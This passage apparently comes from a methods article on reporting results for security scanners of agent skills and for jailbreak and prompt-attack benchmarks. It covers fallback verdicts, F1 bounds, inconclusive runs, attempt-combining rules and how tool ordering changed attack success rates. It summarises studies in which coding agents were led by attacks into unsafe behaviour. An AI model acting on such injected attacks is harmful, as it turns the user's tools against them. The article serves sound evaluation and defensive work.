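In the assisted run, the scanner fell back to the rules for five skills and to another model for one, and it returned no verdict for two. The six fallbacks count towards decision coverage because the scanner returned a judgment, but they are not valid verdicts. Recall, the false-positive rate and F1 use only valid verdicts. The last column shows how far the missing valid verdicts could move F1, using the best-case and worst-case formulas.

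For the assisted run, the valid verdicts include 86 true positives, 9 false negatives and 12 false positives, so F1 is 172 / (172 + 12 + 9), or 0.89. If the scanner had misjudged all eight remaining skills, F1 would be 172 / 201, or 0.86.

The table supports this claim:

> In one run per mode on 200 skills, example-scanner 3.2.0 had an F1 of 0.89 over 192 valid verdicts in assisted mode with example-model-2026-09-01, compared with 0.54 over 200 for its rules alone. Depending on the missing verdicts, the F1 could be between 0.86 and 0.90 for the assisted run and between 0.84 and 0.87 for the live run. The ranges overlap, so these runs do not show which of the two modes is better.

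The first sentence gives the version, the model and the number of verdicts behind each score. The second keeps readers from treating 0.89 and 0.86 as a ranking.

The number of inconclusive runs belongs beside the attack success rate, because the true rate could be higher if some of those runs were unsafe. Zhou and colleagues report that, with the model Qwen3.7-Plus, the agent programs OpenClaw and Claude Code each behaved unsafely in 152 of 328 runs, an attack success rate of 46.3%. But 9 of the OpenClaw runs and 22 of the Claude Code runs were inconclusive. If all of those runs were unsafe, the true rate would be 49.1% for OpenClaw and 53.0% for Claude Code.

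The team also published the causes of the 128 inconclusive runs in the whole study. Most of these runs (97) were inconclusive because the program could not export the agent's output files. Another 14 were inconclusive because a turn of the agent failed, 9 because the session or its history was missing, and 8 because the agent's tools were unavailable.

### A checklist for published results

A reader can check a published scanner result in the following order, starting with the items that determine what the score measures and then moving to those that determine how far to trust a comparison.

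| | Look for | Without it, a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The execution mode, with a definition of terms such as "assisted" | whether the score measures rules, a model or both |
| 2 | Valid verdicts and fallbacks, counted from the cases | how much of the score comes from that mode |
| 3 | Requested and served model, provider, settings and dates | which model the result describes |
| 4 | A rules-only control on the same skills | how much the model contributed |
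| 5 | Coverage for malicious and benign skills separately | whether the scanner avoided the hard cases |
| 6 | The rule for cases without a valid verdict | whether an outage raised or lowered the score |
| 7 | Time limits, attempts and the rule for combining attempts | whether one scanner had more time or more chances |
| 8 | Scanner version, rule set, blocking rule and dataset hash | whether two results come from the same test |
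| 9 | Repeated runs | whether a difference is larger than the usual variation |
| 10 | The case entries, or an independent check of them | whether the other figures are correct |

A missing item limits the conclusions a result can support, but doesn't make the result wrong. For example, a paper that omits the control can still show that a scanner catches 90% of attacks, but not that the scanner needs a model to do so.

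An attempt count is useful only with the rule for combining the attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts. If one success is enough, the attack succeeds about 1% of the time with one attempt, 60% with 90 and 98% with 400. The paper also points out that judging errors accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly sees a success in 1% of failed responses has a 60% chance of recording at least one false success in 90 independent attempts.

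Repetition can also lower the measured success rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a setting that, as it rises from 1 to 10, makes the test for a successful attack stricter. The rate can then drop sharply because the stricter test removes prompts that had succeeded only by chance.

"Three attempts" is also ambiguous for a scanner that checks each skill three times, because the scanner might reject a skill after one block or only if all three scans block it. If each independent scan has a 12% chance of wrongly blocking a benign skill, the scanner's false-positive rate is 32% (1 − 0.88³) under the first rule and 0.2% under the second.

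### Cost and private test data

Keeping a full record takes work, but most of it is done only once. Evaluators have to connect the scanner, the proxy and the script, and test that each failure produces the right entry. They may have to repeat some of this if a new scanner version changes its report. As a rough comparison, Bounite and Iklassov's Python package for testing what caused a result has about 650 lines. The record needs little storage, since a case entry like the ones above takes roughly half a kilobyte and 1,477 of them would take about a megabyte. An evaluator with less time can start by recording the served model, the error and the status of each component, which are enough to find most fallbacks.

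A more serious objection is that a detailed record may reveal private test cases, which attackers could study and developers could use to tune their scanners. The example record contains no skill text, prompts or replies, but other fields can still reveal test content. An error message may quote part of a skill, so a public record should contain only an error code. File hashes are risky too, because anyone with a copy of a skill can compute its hash and check whether it is in the test. Using random case identifiers instead avoids this problem. A hash of the whole dataset is safer, since reproducing it requires every file in the right form.

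An evaluator can publish the record with random identifiers and keep the prompts and replies in a private log. Publishing a hash of that log at the same time lets an auditor confirm later that nobody has changed it. Recording adds little exposure if the test already sends every skill to a hosted model, because the provider already has the text.

Published benchmarks differ in how much data they release. Hong and colleagues released 166,200 output records for harmful requests, with labels and settings. Zhou and colleagues released no code or data with their paper, but their counts were enough to calculate the possible attack success rates above. When test data must remain secret, publishing counts by outcome and cause is a reasonable minimum. Readers then have to trust either those counts or an auditor who has seen the cases.

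### What a complete record cannot show

A complete record shows which components and which model took part in each verdict, but not why a score changed between two runs. Bounite and Iklassov ran Llama-3.1-8B on 400 attack cases, and 118 attacks succeeded with the agent's tools in reverse alphabetical order, compared with 193 in alphabetical order. The model, attacks and server were the same. In the alphabetical run, the attacker's tool came first because the names of the benchmark's attack tools start with a capital letter, and the sorting rule puts capitals before lowercase letters.

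If the record doesn't include the sorting rule, the two runs look identical and the change has no visible cause. A hash of the script would show that the code had changed, but not that this change mattered. Bounite and Iklassov therefore propose that evaluators publish a card with the random seeds, the keys that determine the order of the tools and a hash of the benchmark's code. Others can then repeat the comparison with new keys. The card doesn't stop anyone from reporting false results, as Bounite and Iklassov acknowledge, but it lets others check the evaluators' choices.

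They also propose a test for whether an effect is too large for such details to explain. The evaluator runs each system twice, changing only a detail such as the seed, and calculates the share of verdicts that change. The effect has to exceed the sum of the two systems' shares in both runs. In one example, a defence seemed to lower the attack success rate by 4.5 percentage points with one seed and 1.8 with another. But the change of seed altered 59 of 400 verdicts without the defence and 44 of 400 with it. Those shares add up to 25.8 percentage points, so the reduction couldn't be attributed to the defence.

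This test is deliberately strict. It assumes that every changed verdict could have counted against the effect, so it can miss real improvements. For smaller effects, Bounite and Iklassov run each system several times with randomly chosen tool orders and compare the averages. With six runs per system, this method detected an artificial effect of three points in all 2,000 simulated comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B, a standard test on single runs detected it in 29.5% of comparisons.

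An evaluator can use a similar method to find out why a scanner's score changed. If both the scanner version and the model changed between two runs, and the old versions are still available, the evaluator can separate the two effects by running the old scanner with the new model and the new scanner with the old model. Each combination needs repeated runs because a single run may differ by chance.

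Even a well-supported cause can be misinterpreted. Hong and colleagues compared models available only through an API with models they could run themselves. For 20.3% of the harmful requests, the models they could run themselves gave a harmful answer to the original wording but not after an attack had rewritten it, compared with 4.2% for the API-only models. In some cases the model had failed to understand the rewritten request. The record would show the right model, a normal reply and a valid verdict, so only someone who read the reply would know that the attack had failed because it confused the model.
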